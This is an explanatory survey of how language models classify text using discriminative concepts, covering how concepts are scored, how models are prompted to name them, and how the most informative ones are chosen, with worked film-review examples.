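# The concepts language models use to classify text, and how they differ between models and tasks

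## What is a discriminative concept, and when does a model use one?

Text classification means assigning a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a film review may be classified as "positive" or "negative", a patient's account of symptoms as one of several diseases, and a chatbot's answer as "better" or "worse" than a rival answer. A large language model can do this from an instruction alone, and by default it returns a label without reasons. A discriminative concept is a property of the text that a person can understand and check, and that appears more often in one class than in another. For instance, "complains about waiting time" probably separates bad restaurant reviews from good ones. Researchers collect such concepts to describe in ordinary language what a classifier responds to, but a concept can separate the classes well even when the model doesn't use it.

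### How a language model assigns a class

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes two ways to classify text with such a model. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small classifier to a pre-trained encoder (a network that turns the tokens into vectors of numbers) and train the two together on labelled examples. For a new text, the system computes a probability for every class and chooses the most probable one. Prompting needs no further training. The prompt describes the task, quotes the text and ends with a cue such as "Polarity:", and the model generates the next token. A prompt with only an instruction is "zero-shot", and one that also includes a few solved examples is "few-shot".

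Behind the prompted label there is a number. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, work with the log-odds of the label tokens. For film reviews their formula becomes

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{negative}\mid x) - \log P(\text{positive}\mid x) = z\cdot(u_{\text{neg}} - u_{\text{pos}}),$$

where $z$ is the model's final internal vector for the prompt and each $u$ is the fixed vector that the model holds for a label token. Above zero, the label is "negative". The log-odds are useful because an edit to the review can move them without flipping the label.

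A fine-tuned model learns what a label means from examples, whereas a zero-shot model has only the label's name, any description in the prompt, and what it learned in pre-training. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, compared the approaches on 32 datasets in eight languages and found that zero-shot classification did well on sentiment but worse than other approaches on the remaining tasks. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with fine-tuned models ahead of most large ones on genre and topic, and attributes this to label sets that follow specific guidelines. If that explanation is right, a zero-shot model's concept of "negative" should be close to an annotator's, but its concept of an institution's topic code may not be. Newer models may have closed the performance gap.

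### What counts as a concept

Take this review:

> Lovely photography and a cast I would watch in anything, but I want those two and a half hours back.

A film review can make clear that the writer feels the film wasted their time without using the words "waste", "boring" or "time". "Says the film wasted the viewer's time" is a concept in the sense used here because many wordings can express it, and no particular token is required.

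Definitions of a concept vary. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), which takes its examples from images, says that a precise definition is hard and lists desirable properties instead. A concept should mean something on its own, its examples should resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, and its presence should be necessary for correctly predicting the class. That last requirement is better left out of the definition, because whether a concept matters to the prediction is what one wants to find out. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) treat a concept as a description of a pattern that the model has learned to represent. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat it as a hidden variable, such as tense or sentiment, that helped to generate the text. For classification, it is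 simplest to define concepts as properties of the text, which a person can check, and to treat their relation to the model as an open question. A concept set is then the list obtained for one model on one dataset by one procedure, and it may change if any of these changes.

### Named, driving and activation concepts

Suppose a model labels the review above "negative". The claim that it "uses the concept of wasted time" could mean several things.

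Saying that a model uses a concept could mean that the model states it. For example, someone shows the model a batch of reviews it labelled negative and a batch it labelled positive, and asks what separates them. The model answers "says the film wasted the viewer's time", which is a named concept. How to word the question and how faithful the reply is are separate topics. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. Feldhus and Kopf summarize a series of studies by noting that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

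It could mean that the complaint changes the label. Rewrite the end of the review as "and it runs for two and a half hours", and leave the rest alone. If the log-odds of "negative" fall sharply, or the label flips, the complaint is a driving concept for this review. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the general definition. For a classifier output $f$ and a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0),

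$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=0)].$$

The $do$ stands for an intervention, which means adding or removing the concept while holding everything else fixed, rather than relying on texts that happen to have or lack it. The result is an average over texts, which can hide differences between them. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept explanations, therefore separates the effect on one text from the effect on the population of texts. A complaint about wasted time might decide the label of a mixed review like this one but have no effect on the label of a review that already harshly criticizes the script.

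It could also mean that something inside the model responds to the complaint. The model computes a vector at every layer, and Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, treat concepts as directions in that vector space. For models that generate text, they read the vector at the token just before the label, where information about the whole sentence has collected. If the vector has a large component along some direction for reviews that complain of wasted time, and almost none for other reviews, that direction is an activation concept. The model may still not use it, because later layers can discard information from earlier ones. So Le Bail and colleagues also switch a direction off and measure how much the class probabilities shift. They report the average shift both over all sentences and over only those in which the direction was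 active, because a concept that matters a great deal in a few texts looks negligible in the overall average.

None of these claims implies another. A model's explanation can cite wasted time as the criterion even if removing that complaint from the review doesn't change the classification. The classification can also depend on a review's length when the explanation never mentions it.

### Scoring a single concept

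A concept's discriminative power is how much one learns about a text's class by learning whether the concept is present. To measure it, an annotator, who may be a person or a model, marks whether each text contains the concept. The proposer is the model that suggested the concept, and the target model is the one whose classifications need explaining. One model can fill all three roles.

The plainest score is the difference in rates:

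$$\Delta = P(C=1 \mid \text{negative}) - P(C=1 \mid \text{positive}).$$

Information gain measures the same thing in bits. It starts from the entropy of the class, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is 1 bit when two classes are equally common, and subtracts the entropy that remains once the concept is known:

$$IG(Y;C) = H(Y) - \sum_{c\in\{0,1\}} P(C=c)\,H(Y\mid C=c).$$

Suppose the target model labels 100 reviews negative and 100 positive, and the annotator finds "says the film wasted the viewer's time" in 60 of the negative ones and 10 of the positive ones. The difference in rates is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Of the 70 reviews with the complaint, the model labeled 60 negative, which leaves an entropy of about 0.59 bits. Of the 130 reviews without it, the model labeled 40 negative, which leaves about 0.89 bits. The weighted average is 0.35 × 0.59 + 0.65 × 0.89 ≈ 0.79 bits, so the information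 gain is about 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 bits out of a possible 1.

A concept can score high without being informative to a reader. For example, "has a negative tone" might well occur in all 100 negative reviews and no positive ones, giving it a perfect difference of 1.0 and an information gain of one bit. But it is a label paraphrase, a concept that only restates the class, so it doesn't explain why the model called those reviews negative.

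The scores also depend on the quality of the marks. The usual check is to have two annotators mark the same texts and compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator finds the complaint in 70 of the 200 reviews and they agree on 170, the observed agreement is 85%. The agreement expected by chance is 54.5%, so kappa is about 0.67.

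### True labels or the model's own predictions

In that example the classes came from the model. Most datasets also have true labels, such as the star rating the reviewer gave, but scores computed against those labels describe the dataset rather than the model.

Suppose the model labels 180 of the 200 reviews correctly. Ten of its mistakes are mixed reviews like the one above, which it labeled negative even though their writers liked the film. All ten contain the complaint. The other ten are ironic negative reviews that it labeled positive, and none of them contains the complaint. Based on the true labels, the complaint appears in 50 negative and 20 positive reviews.

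| Classes taken from | Negative reviews with the complaint | Positive reviews with the complaint | Difference in rates | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
| True labels, mistakes as described | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.07 bits |
| True labels, the same number of mistakes spread evenly | 55 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.13 bits |

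Although the model is 90% accurate, the information gain falls by two thirds. The last row shows that the number of mistakes accounts for only part of the drop. The rest comes from the mistakes clustering around this complaint, which a researcher who looked only at the true labels would miss.

For this reason, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, first replace the true labels with the target model's own predictions. They do this for sentiment, diagnosis and LLM judges, which are language models that rate or compare responses. The target model also proposes the concepts and annotates the texts for them. That keeps the concepts close to the model's own reading of the texts, but they acknowledge that its annotations and self-assessments may be unfaithful. For instance, a model that has predicted "negative" might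 be more likely to mark a text as containing a complaint.

The gap between data and model also appears in real measurements. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite restaurant reviews to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping the rest the same, which turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Changing bad service to good raised human readers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average. The same edits raised the ratings predicted by BERT, an older language model fine-tuned on such reviews, by 1.42 stars. For food, the increases were 1.84 stars for readers and 1.90 for BERT. Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned, and the effects mostly rank in the same order, but the effect of service was about 45% larger in the model than among readers.

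### Why a good score is still only a correlation

Scoring a concept against the model's predictions still doesn't show that the model uses it, because the 60 and the 10 only count what occurs together with the model's answer. Reviews that complain of wasted time also tend to complain of a dull plot, so the model may be reacting to the plot.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. To test whether the network used colour, they switched a bar's colour and changed nothing else. The prediction stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet if the network labels the bars correctly, "is red" has a difference in rates of 0.8 and an information gain of about 0.53 bits, more than double the information gain for the film complaint. TCAV, an established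 method that represents concepts as directions in a network's activations, gave colour a score of 1.0.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar effect in real data. Its model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Chen and colleagues divided the credit for each prediction among the features with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The version that respects correlations in the data gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with features that the model did use. The version that breaks those correlations by intervention gave it none. Chen and colleagues still see a use for the correlational version, which recovered more of the true causes in a simulated search for genes behind a drug response. It is suited to learning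 about the world, but someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs the interventional version, which describes the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, finds that most methods for crediting input features measure association, and that they measure causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

A model's predictions are also not enough to determine what drives them. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four model families (developers' lines such as Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini) on yes-or-no questions. Across pairs of models, one model's log-odds accounted for a median of 72% of the variation in the other's. When the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far the log-odds moved, the figure was 45%. This suggests that two models can largely agree on the answers while depending on different parts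 of the text, though the evidence is indirect because the researchers removed sentences rather than concepts.

### Classifiers and codes built from concepts

Some researchers avoid the problem by building the concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model first scores a text on named concepts, then predicts the class using only those scores. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to hate speech, using a language model to estimate how likely it is that each adjective on a fixed list describes the text. People can inspect how the bottleneck model makes its predictions, but this doesn't explain how other models make theirs.

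A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the target model's outputs. One of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested fits a logistic regression from concept labels to the target model's predictions, then changes one concept and measures how the regression's output changes. This method accounts for the other concepts on the list. But if the list omits what drives the target model's predictions, the regression attributes that influence to whichever listed concept correlates with it.

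Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for activation concepts. An SAE is a network that represents a model's activation vector with a few of its many features, then rebuilds the vector from them, so each feature corresponds to one direction. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept a person would recognise. Liu and colleagues object that the theoretical relation between features and concepts remains unclear, which makes it hard to say when a feature has captured a concept.

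### From fixed lists to free text

In earlier work, researchers had to choose the concepts in advance. They picked the four aspects of the restaurant reviews, and TCAV needs a set of examples for every concept it tests. With a fixed list, researchers can check each concept carefully, but they can't discover that a model reacts to something nobody thought of. Feldhus and Kopf describe a shift towards having a language model write the descriptions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), for example, the prompt presents passages of film reviews that strongly activate a learned concept and asks for a summary in no more than ten words, or "No relation found" if the passages have nothing in common. This removes the limit of a fixed list, but according to Feldhus and Kopf, the descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the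 model that writes them, and are often too broad.

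## How can a language model be asked to name what separates the classes?

A researcher who wants a list of named concepts has to decide what to show the proposer. The prompt can contain the class names alone, sample texts from each class, or only the texts that an existing list of concepts fails to separate. The labels on those texts can come from people or from the target model. The result is always a list of short phrases, but what the list describes depends on the prompt and the labels. A list made from class names reflects what the proposer expects of each class, and only a list based on the target model's labels might describe how that model classifies texts.

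### From class names alone

A language model can be asked for the features of each class without being given any texts to classify. Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, gave ChatGPT four human-written examples of "key features that are often present in a {class}", with the class name filled in, and asked for a set number of further features in the same format. This method takes only one query per class and produced 208 concepts for SST2, a standard set of film reviews.

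Such a list reflects the proposer's idea of a negative review. It can't capture anything peculiar to the dataset, such as a habit its reviewers share. A classifier built on the list can be accurate for reasons other than the quality of the concepts. Sun and colleagues used a second model to score how similar each review was to each concept, and trained a concept bottleneck model on the scores. It classified 91.4% of SST2 correctly, against 94.2% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Accuracy rose to 94.7% with a correction step that sets a concept's training score to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed the concept for a different class from the review's true one. After the correction, a training score above zero for any concept on the "negative" list is enough to identify the review as negative, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts fit the reviews.

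In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) tested how well a model can choose useful features without seeing any data, using tables rather than texts. They gave the model column names, such as "blood pressure", and the outcome to predict, such as heart failure. In one version the model rated each column from 0 to 1, in another it ranked the whole list, and in a third it picked columns one at a time, given those it had already picked. Prediction models trained on GPT-4's choices did about as well as those trained on columns chosen by LASSO, a regression method that examines the data and drops uninformative columns. Memorised datasets probably don't explain this, because four of the 14 small datasets came out after the models' training data ended.

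The columns had already passed one selection, since somebody thought them worth recording, and a review has no columns. Still, the result matters for everything that follows. A model can name predictive features without looking at the data, so a sensible list is no evidence that it read the texts. (Whether a model's importance ratings match what drives its own answers is a separate question.)

### From two groups of texts

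The alternative is to show the proposer texts from both classes and ask for the difference. The primary work is *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, by Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022). GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at the time, so they showed it five texts from each group, followed by the cue "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 completed the sentence, for example with "is more positive". They cut the reply at the first comma or full stop because GPT-3 otherwise tended to add a claim about the other group, which would have given a checker two claims to test at once.

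Ten texts are too few to support a claim about thousands, so Zhong and colleagues repeated the prompt with different samples until they had 60 candidates. A second model, the verifier, then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, and judged which text in each pair fitted a candidate better. The candidates ranked highest when the verifier most often chose the text from the right group.

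They tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class. A task counted as solved if one of the top five candidates meant the same, or nearly the same, as a human description. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without a verifier solved 4 of the 54 (7%). Adding the verifier raised this to 17, fine-tuning the proposer on made-up problems of the same kind raised it to 33 (61%), and using a 175-billion-parameter proposer raised it to 41 (76%). These percentages are out of date, since current models follow such an instruction without special training and accept far longer prompts. But methods still use one step to propose concepts from a few texts and another to check them on many.

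The method also identified what separates the classes in SUBJ, a dataset that researchers used to test whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. From the texts, the system found that SUBJ contrasts film reviews with plot summaries, which a prompt containing only the words "subjective" and "objective" could not have revealed. Zhong and colleagues say that researchers had missed this contrast in many recent papers.

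Two groups of texts usually differ in many ways, most of which are beside the point. In a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added the user's goal to the prompt, for example "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". To test whether the goal helped, they generated pairs of collections with a planted distraction. One collection might be about sport and in English, the other about art and in French, with a goal that concerned only the topic. With the goal in the prompt, the system gave the right answer 12% more often. They score a candidate $h$ by

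$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}[T(h,x)],$$

which is the difference in rates again, except that $T$ is a certainty between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no mark. The final scoring uses texts that the proposer had no access to.

A candidate that only restates the class labels can get a perfect $V$ of 1. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "achieves higher scores", when group A holds essays with high marks, group B holds essays with low marks, and the goal is to learn how the writing differs. To catch such candidates, they had people or a language model separately rate how relevant each candidate was to the goal.

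Many prompts include both class names and texts. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a description of the dataset, a definition of the class to predict and 40 random rows. GPT-4o returned a list of features and a prompt for measuring each one, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini filled in the values. They used five datasets, including research abstracts, hate speech and bank customers' queries. On the abstracts, these features predicted about as well as the 768-number vectors from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, and people considered most of the generated features relevant.

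Relevance is a weak test here, because a feature that GPT-4o made up from the class definition would also look relevant. The bank queries, for example, fall into 77 classes, so 40 rows leave at least 37 classes without an example. GPT-4o had to get any features for those classes from somewhere else.

### From errors

A language model that proposes concepts from random samples tends to name the same obvious differences repeatedly. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing GPT-4 only the examples that the Text Bottleneck Model mispredicts using its current concepts. GPT-4 builds this concept bottleneck model one concept at a time, in up to 30 rounds.

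Suppose the list of concepts for restaurant reviews contains "atmosphere" and "food quality". One reviewer praises both but finds the menu limited, and gives three stars. Another praises both and the choice of dishes, and gives five. The two reviews look identical on the current list, so the classifier must get at least one wrong. The proposal step collects such cases and puts them in a prompt with the description of the dataset, the meaning of the labels and the concepts already found. GPT-4 might suggest "menu variety". It must also write a question to ask of each review, the permitted answers and a guide to choosing between them. A second prompt repairs ambiguous questions.

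In the measurement step, GPT-4 answers the question for every review and quotes the passage it relied on. A wide choice is scored +1, a narrow one −1, and a review that is unclear or doesn't address the question 0. The prediction step is a linear or logistic regression, so each concept contributes its score times a learned weight. A new concept stays on the list only if it improves the predictions by more than a set margin.

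Ludan and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 training and 250 test texts each. The table gives averages and includes models from that time for comparison.

| Datasets | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 with up to 10 examples | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentiment classifications (accuracy) | 0.896 | 0.840 | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| Three rating tasks, including hate speech (squared error, lower is better) | 0.671 | 0.783 | 0.593 | 0.866 |
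| Six others: inference, topic, patents, citations, fake news, partisanship (accuracy) | 0.745 | 0.765 | 0.823 | 0.718 |

Using concepts barely reduced accuracy on sentiment tasks, but on fake news the Text Bottleneck Model's accuracy was 0.755, compared with 0.950 for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Part of the problem was that GPT-4 measured concepts less reliably in news texts. On the median concept, its answers matched those of human annotators for about 89% of restaurant reviews but only 55% of news texts. For a news concept called "Fact Checking", GPT-4 answered that a text could be fact-checked, although it had no access to outside sources.

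Three of the paper's authors inspected the concepts on six datasets and judged a quarter redundant and 15% "leaky", which means that the concept performs the classification itself. Leaky concepts arise because the loop keeps a concept if it reduces the error, and a restatement of the label reduces the error most. On the Yelp reviews, for instance, the big improvement came with "customer recommendation", which is close to asking how many stars the customer gave.

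This loop measures errors against the true labels. To describe a target model instead, one would replace the labels with the model's predictions. The loop would then search for whatever the current concepts fail to explain about the model.

### Reading the texts or reciting the class

With any of these prompts, the proposer can repeat what people usually say about good slogans or bad restaurants and ignore the texts it was given. *DSAI* (Cho, Ka and colleagues, December 2024) has the clearest test of this.

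One study used advertising slogans and titles of research papers. From published advice, the researchers compiled nine criteria for a good slogan and twelve for a good title. GPT-4o checked 3,000 texts of each kind against these criteria. For each kind, the 600 texts that met the most criteria became the good group, and the 600 that met the fewest became the bad group. The researchers then asked GPT-4o what characterises the high-quality texts. In one condition it saw only the good group, and in another it saw both groups with their labels. In other conditions, the researchers presented the bad texts as the good ones or swapped the two labels. In the final condition, they showed it no texts.

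GPT-4o named nearly the same features when the labels were flipped, even though the prompts explicitly told it to consider the data. If it had based its answers on the texts, they should have changed completely. When it was shown only bad texts presented as good, 89.5% of the features it named for slogans and 94.1% of those for titles were also on the list it had made from the texts that really were good. When it was shown both groups with the labels swapped, the overlap was 81.8% for slogans and 89.5% for titles.

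The next table shows how many of the expert criteria each list recovered.

| What GPT-4o was working from | Slogan criteria recovered | Title criteria recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No texts | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Good texts | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Bad texts presented as good | 94.4% | 45.8% |
| Both groups | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Both groups, labels swapped | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| The DSAI procedure, all criteria it kept | 100% | 83.3% |

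GPT-4o did better with no slogans than with 600 good ones. Among the direct prompts, it did best when the slogans labeled "good" were actually the worst in the collection. The order of the rows means little, because with nine criteria each one changes the score by 11 points, but correct labels gave no visible advantage. Many of the features also separated the groups poorly. Of the 17 features that GPT-4o named for slogans after seeing both groups, eight were ones where fewer than 60% of the slogans with the feature came from the good group.

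Hiding the purpose of the task didn't help either. When Cho and colleagues showed GPT-4o unlabelled groups without saying that the question was about quality, it gave vague, generic descriptions.

Their own procedure, DSAI, breaks the question into steps so that the model has less opportunity to recite what it already knows. GPT-4o first lists aspects under which any text could be examined, such as syntax or clarity, without being told the task. It then describes each text under each aspect and groups similar descriptions. The last step counts which descriptions are more common among the good texts. This recovered all nine criteria for slogans and ten of the twelve for titles. DSAI did well partly because it kept 235 criteria for slogans, while a direct prompt gave 17 or 18, and a longer list has more chances to match. When only strongly one-sided criteria are kept, recall falls to 77.8%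 for slogans and 75.0% for titles according to the paper's table, though its text gives a higher figure for titles at the same cut-off.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o's answers didn't depend on the texts, but it doesn't show that the answers were wrong. GPT-4o had itself sorted the texts by the expert criteria, so the advice it recited was mostly true of them. If a dataset departed from common opinion, answering this way would produce wrong answers.

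*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with newer, better models. It used no class labels, so GPT-4o couldn't rely on expectations about the classes. GPT-4o compared each text with five others drawn at random and named five features that set it apart. The method then kept the features that most helped a smaller model predict the wording of the texts. On product reviews, news and encyclopedia entries with hidden categories, these features matched the categories better than those GPT-4o named after seeing 100 texts at once. This advantage appeared only when the selection step was added to the comparisons.

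By October 2026 the proposer was GPT-5.4, and asking it directly still fell short. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, generated 200 job application letters with 16 planted features to recover, such as years of experience or work on open-source software. Shown the whole collection, or several samples of it, GPT-5.4 missed some of the features and ran others together. Comparing letters two at a time recovered all 16. For every pair, a model names the features on which the letters differ and says which letter is stronger on each. A statistical model then combines thousands of these small verdicts. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two letters on feature $k$, it assumes

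$$P(\text{feature } k \text{ comes up}) = \sigma(f(\Delta)+\gamma_k), \qquad P(\text{first letter wins}\mid \text{it comes up}) = \sigma(\Delta+\beta),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $f$ grows with the size of the difference. The term $\gamma_k$ absorbs a general fondness for mentioning feature $k$, and $\beta$ absorbs a preference for whichever letter comes first in the prompt. A habit of bringing up education in every comparison thus ends up in $\gamma_k$ and doesn't make education look important. Most of the planted features are what anyone would expect to matter in a job application, so this is a test for omissions and blurring. It can't tell reading from reciting as the flipped labels could.

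A language model's expectations about the classes are sometimes enough to separate them. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no features from the class names and some labelled examples, then revise them over 15 rounds based on the classifier's errors. On news topics, where class names such as "Sports" and "Business" are self-explanatory, revision did not improve accuracy (82.7% before, 81.3% after). Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 41.0% on seven classes of emotion, whose boundaries are fairly arbitrary, and from 65.3% to 69.0% on credit risk. The test sets held about 100 items, so these gains amount to a handful of cases each. The changes in the features are more informative than the gains in accuracy. A feature about concrete threats, which separates anger from other emotions, replaced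 "Presence of exclamation marks", and the credit features came to include numerical thresholds that no one could guess from the class names.

### From the target model's own predictions

To have a model explain how it sorts texts, researchers first ask it to label each text in a separate query. They then group the texts by predicted label, show the model both groups in a new prompt, and ask for the difference. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use a method of this kind.

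This is less like introspection than it sounds, because nothing from the earlier queries carries over into the fresh prompt. Like any other reader, the model has only the two groups of texts to go on. It does process them with the same network that labelled them, which could help it identify what it responded to. But it also has the same expectations about the word "negative", and its answer may well repeat those.

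If the target model is 90% accurate, its groups are almost the same as the true classes, and a random sample of ten texts contains on average one that it got wrong. The proposer will therefore mostly describe the dataset rather than the model. It's better to pick texts on which the model and the true labels disagree. In the earlier example of 200 film reviews, 100 were by writers who liked the film. The model called 10 of these negative, and all 10 complain of wasted time. It called the other 90 positive, and 10 of those complain. The difference in rates is 0.89 for these 100 reviews, compared with 0.50 for the full set, so the complaint would be hard to miss even in a small sample. Zhong and colleagues included similar problems in their 2023 collection, with texts that a model had classified correctly in one group and its mistakes in the other.

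One can also ask a model for its reasons as it decides. Arnaudo and colleagues audit a model's choices using the reasons it gives while comparing two items. They then break its overall preference down into the features it cited, though these are still only concepts the model named.

### One elicitation written out

Suppose the target model has labelled a set of film reviews, and group A below holds four that it called negative. The prompt could run like this:

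> A classifier sorted these eight film reviews into groups A and B. List up to five properties that are more common in group A than in group B. A reader must be able to tell whether a review has each property without seeing the other reviews. Write each property as a completion of the sentence "This review …". Do not describe the reviewer's overall opinion. After each property, give the numbers of the reviews that have it.
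>
> Group A
> 1. The photography is lovely and I would watch this cast in anything, but I want those two and a half hours back.
> 2. I laughed once, at the wrong moment.
> 3. I could have spent those ninety minutes descaling the kettle.
> 4. The costumes were nice. My sister walked out before the wedding and had the better evening.
>
> Group B
> 5. It runs for nearly three hours and I would have sat through a fourth.
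> 6. The plot makes no sense at all and I have already booked to see it again.
> 7. Dad cried at the harbour scene, and he never cries.
> 8. The sets were cheap and the accents were wobbly, and I grinned the whole way home.

"Uses more emotional language" would be a weak answer because two annotators would disagree about which reviews it covers, and it is hardly more common in group A. "Expresses disappointment with the film" just paraphrases the label. The ban on overall opinions should prevent such answers, but often won't.

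"Criticises the plot or the acting" is the most misleading of these answers. Of the eight reviews, it applies to 6 and 8, both in group B, and to none in group A. But it looks convincing because it is specific, easy to check and what one expects of a bad review. Requiring review numbers is meant to expose this kind of answer.

A usable concept is "says the film wasted the viewer's time". It applies to reviews 1 and 3, and to review 4 if a hint counts. It doesn't apply to review 5, which mentions the running time without complaining, so the concept is not just whether a review mentions length.

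Naming the groups also allows the flipped test, which runs the prompt again with "rated negative" above reviews 5 to 8 and "rated positive" above the others. If the proposer still describes the reviews marked negative as complaining of wasted time, it took that description from the label. If it describes them as admitting a fault but enjoying the film anyway, it based its answer on their text.

Eight reviews are too few to confirm the concepts they suggest, so an annotator has to check each candidate against fresh reviews before anyone chooses between them, by Bayesian selection or otherwise. The annotator needs each concept to be worded precisely. Review 4, for example, never says outright that the film wasted anybody's time, but it mentions a sister who had a better evening, and the annotator has to know whether that counts. Ludan and colleagues had GPT-4 write an answer guide for every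 concept, which serves this purpose. Here the guide might read: "Present if the review says or implies that the time would have been better spent on something else; absent if it only mentions how long the film is."

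## How are the most discriminative concepts chosen from the candidates?

A language model can easily propose fifty concepts, but a useful explanation can include perhaps five. The simplest way to choose is to score each candidate on its own, by difference in rates or information gain, and keep the five highest. The resulting list tends to repeat one concept in several wordings, with a paraphrase of the label at the top.

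### Why the top of the ranking makes a poor list

The target model labelled 100 of the 200 film reviews negative and the other 100 positive. Suppose an annotator has marked each review for three candidate concepts.

| Concept | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Information gain alone | Gain once "wasted time" is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Says the film wasted the viewer's time" | 60 | 10 | 0.21 bits | – |
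| "Names something the viewer would rather have done" | 54 | 9 | 0.18 bits | 0 bits |
| "Complains about the dialogue" | 40 | 10 | 0.09 bits | 0.07 bits |

All 63 reviews that name a better pastime also complain of wasted time, as do seven other reviews. The model labelled six in seven of each group negative (54 of the 63 and six of the seven). So once we know whether a review complains of wasted time, knowing whether it names a pastime adds nothing about its label. Complaints about the dialogue are rarer, but they do add information, because in this example they are equally common among negative reviews with and without the complaint about time, and equally common among positive reviews with and without it.

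A ranking would pick wasted time and the better pastime, which together give 0.21 bits and predict 75% of the labels. Wasted time and dialogue give 0.28 bits and predict 78.5%. To find the better pair, one scores each candidate $C$ by what it adds to the set $S$ of concepts already chosen:

$$IG(Y;C\mid S) = H(Y\mid S) - H(Y\mid S,C).$$

Scoring each concept by its residual gain, or how much it adds to the concepts already chosen, removes near-duplicates but makes label paraphrases more harmful. Once a perfect paraphrase such as "has a negative tone" is on the list, no other concept can add anything, so the search would stop with one useless concept. Paraphrases therefore need a separate remedy.

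### Comparing wordings and comparing marks

The easiest remedy is to filter the candidate phrases. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), which studies image classification, discards any candidate that contains a class name. It then turns the remaining phrases into vectors and drops any phrase whose cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.9. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a similar filter that also removes phrases close in meaning to a class name. On a dataset with 100 image classes, this filter reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5.

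Such filters don't check how a concept applies to the texts. "Mock sincerity" contains no class name, yet it nearly restates the question of whether a text is sarcastic. The concepts of wasted time and a better pastime share hardly a word, but their marks correlate at 0.92 across the 200 reviews, so comparing marks is the safer way to find duplicates.

Arnaudo and colleagues measured the redundancy of whole lists of features with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the features' scores. The ratio is $k$ for $k$ uncorrelated features and 1 for $k$ copies of the same feature. Their texts came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. GPT-5.4 named 16 features of a persuasive reply from a description of the task alone, and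 these were equivalent to about four independent features. Sixteen features found by comparing pairs of exchanges were equivalent to between six and eight.

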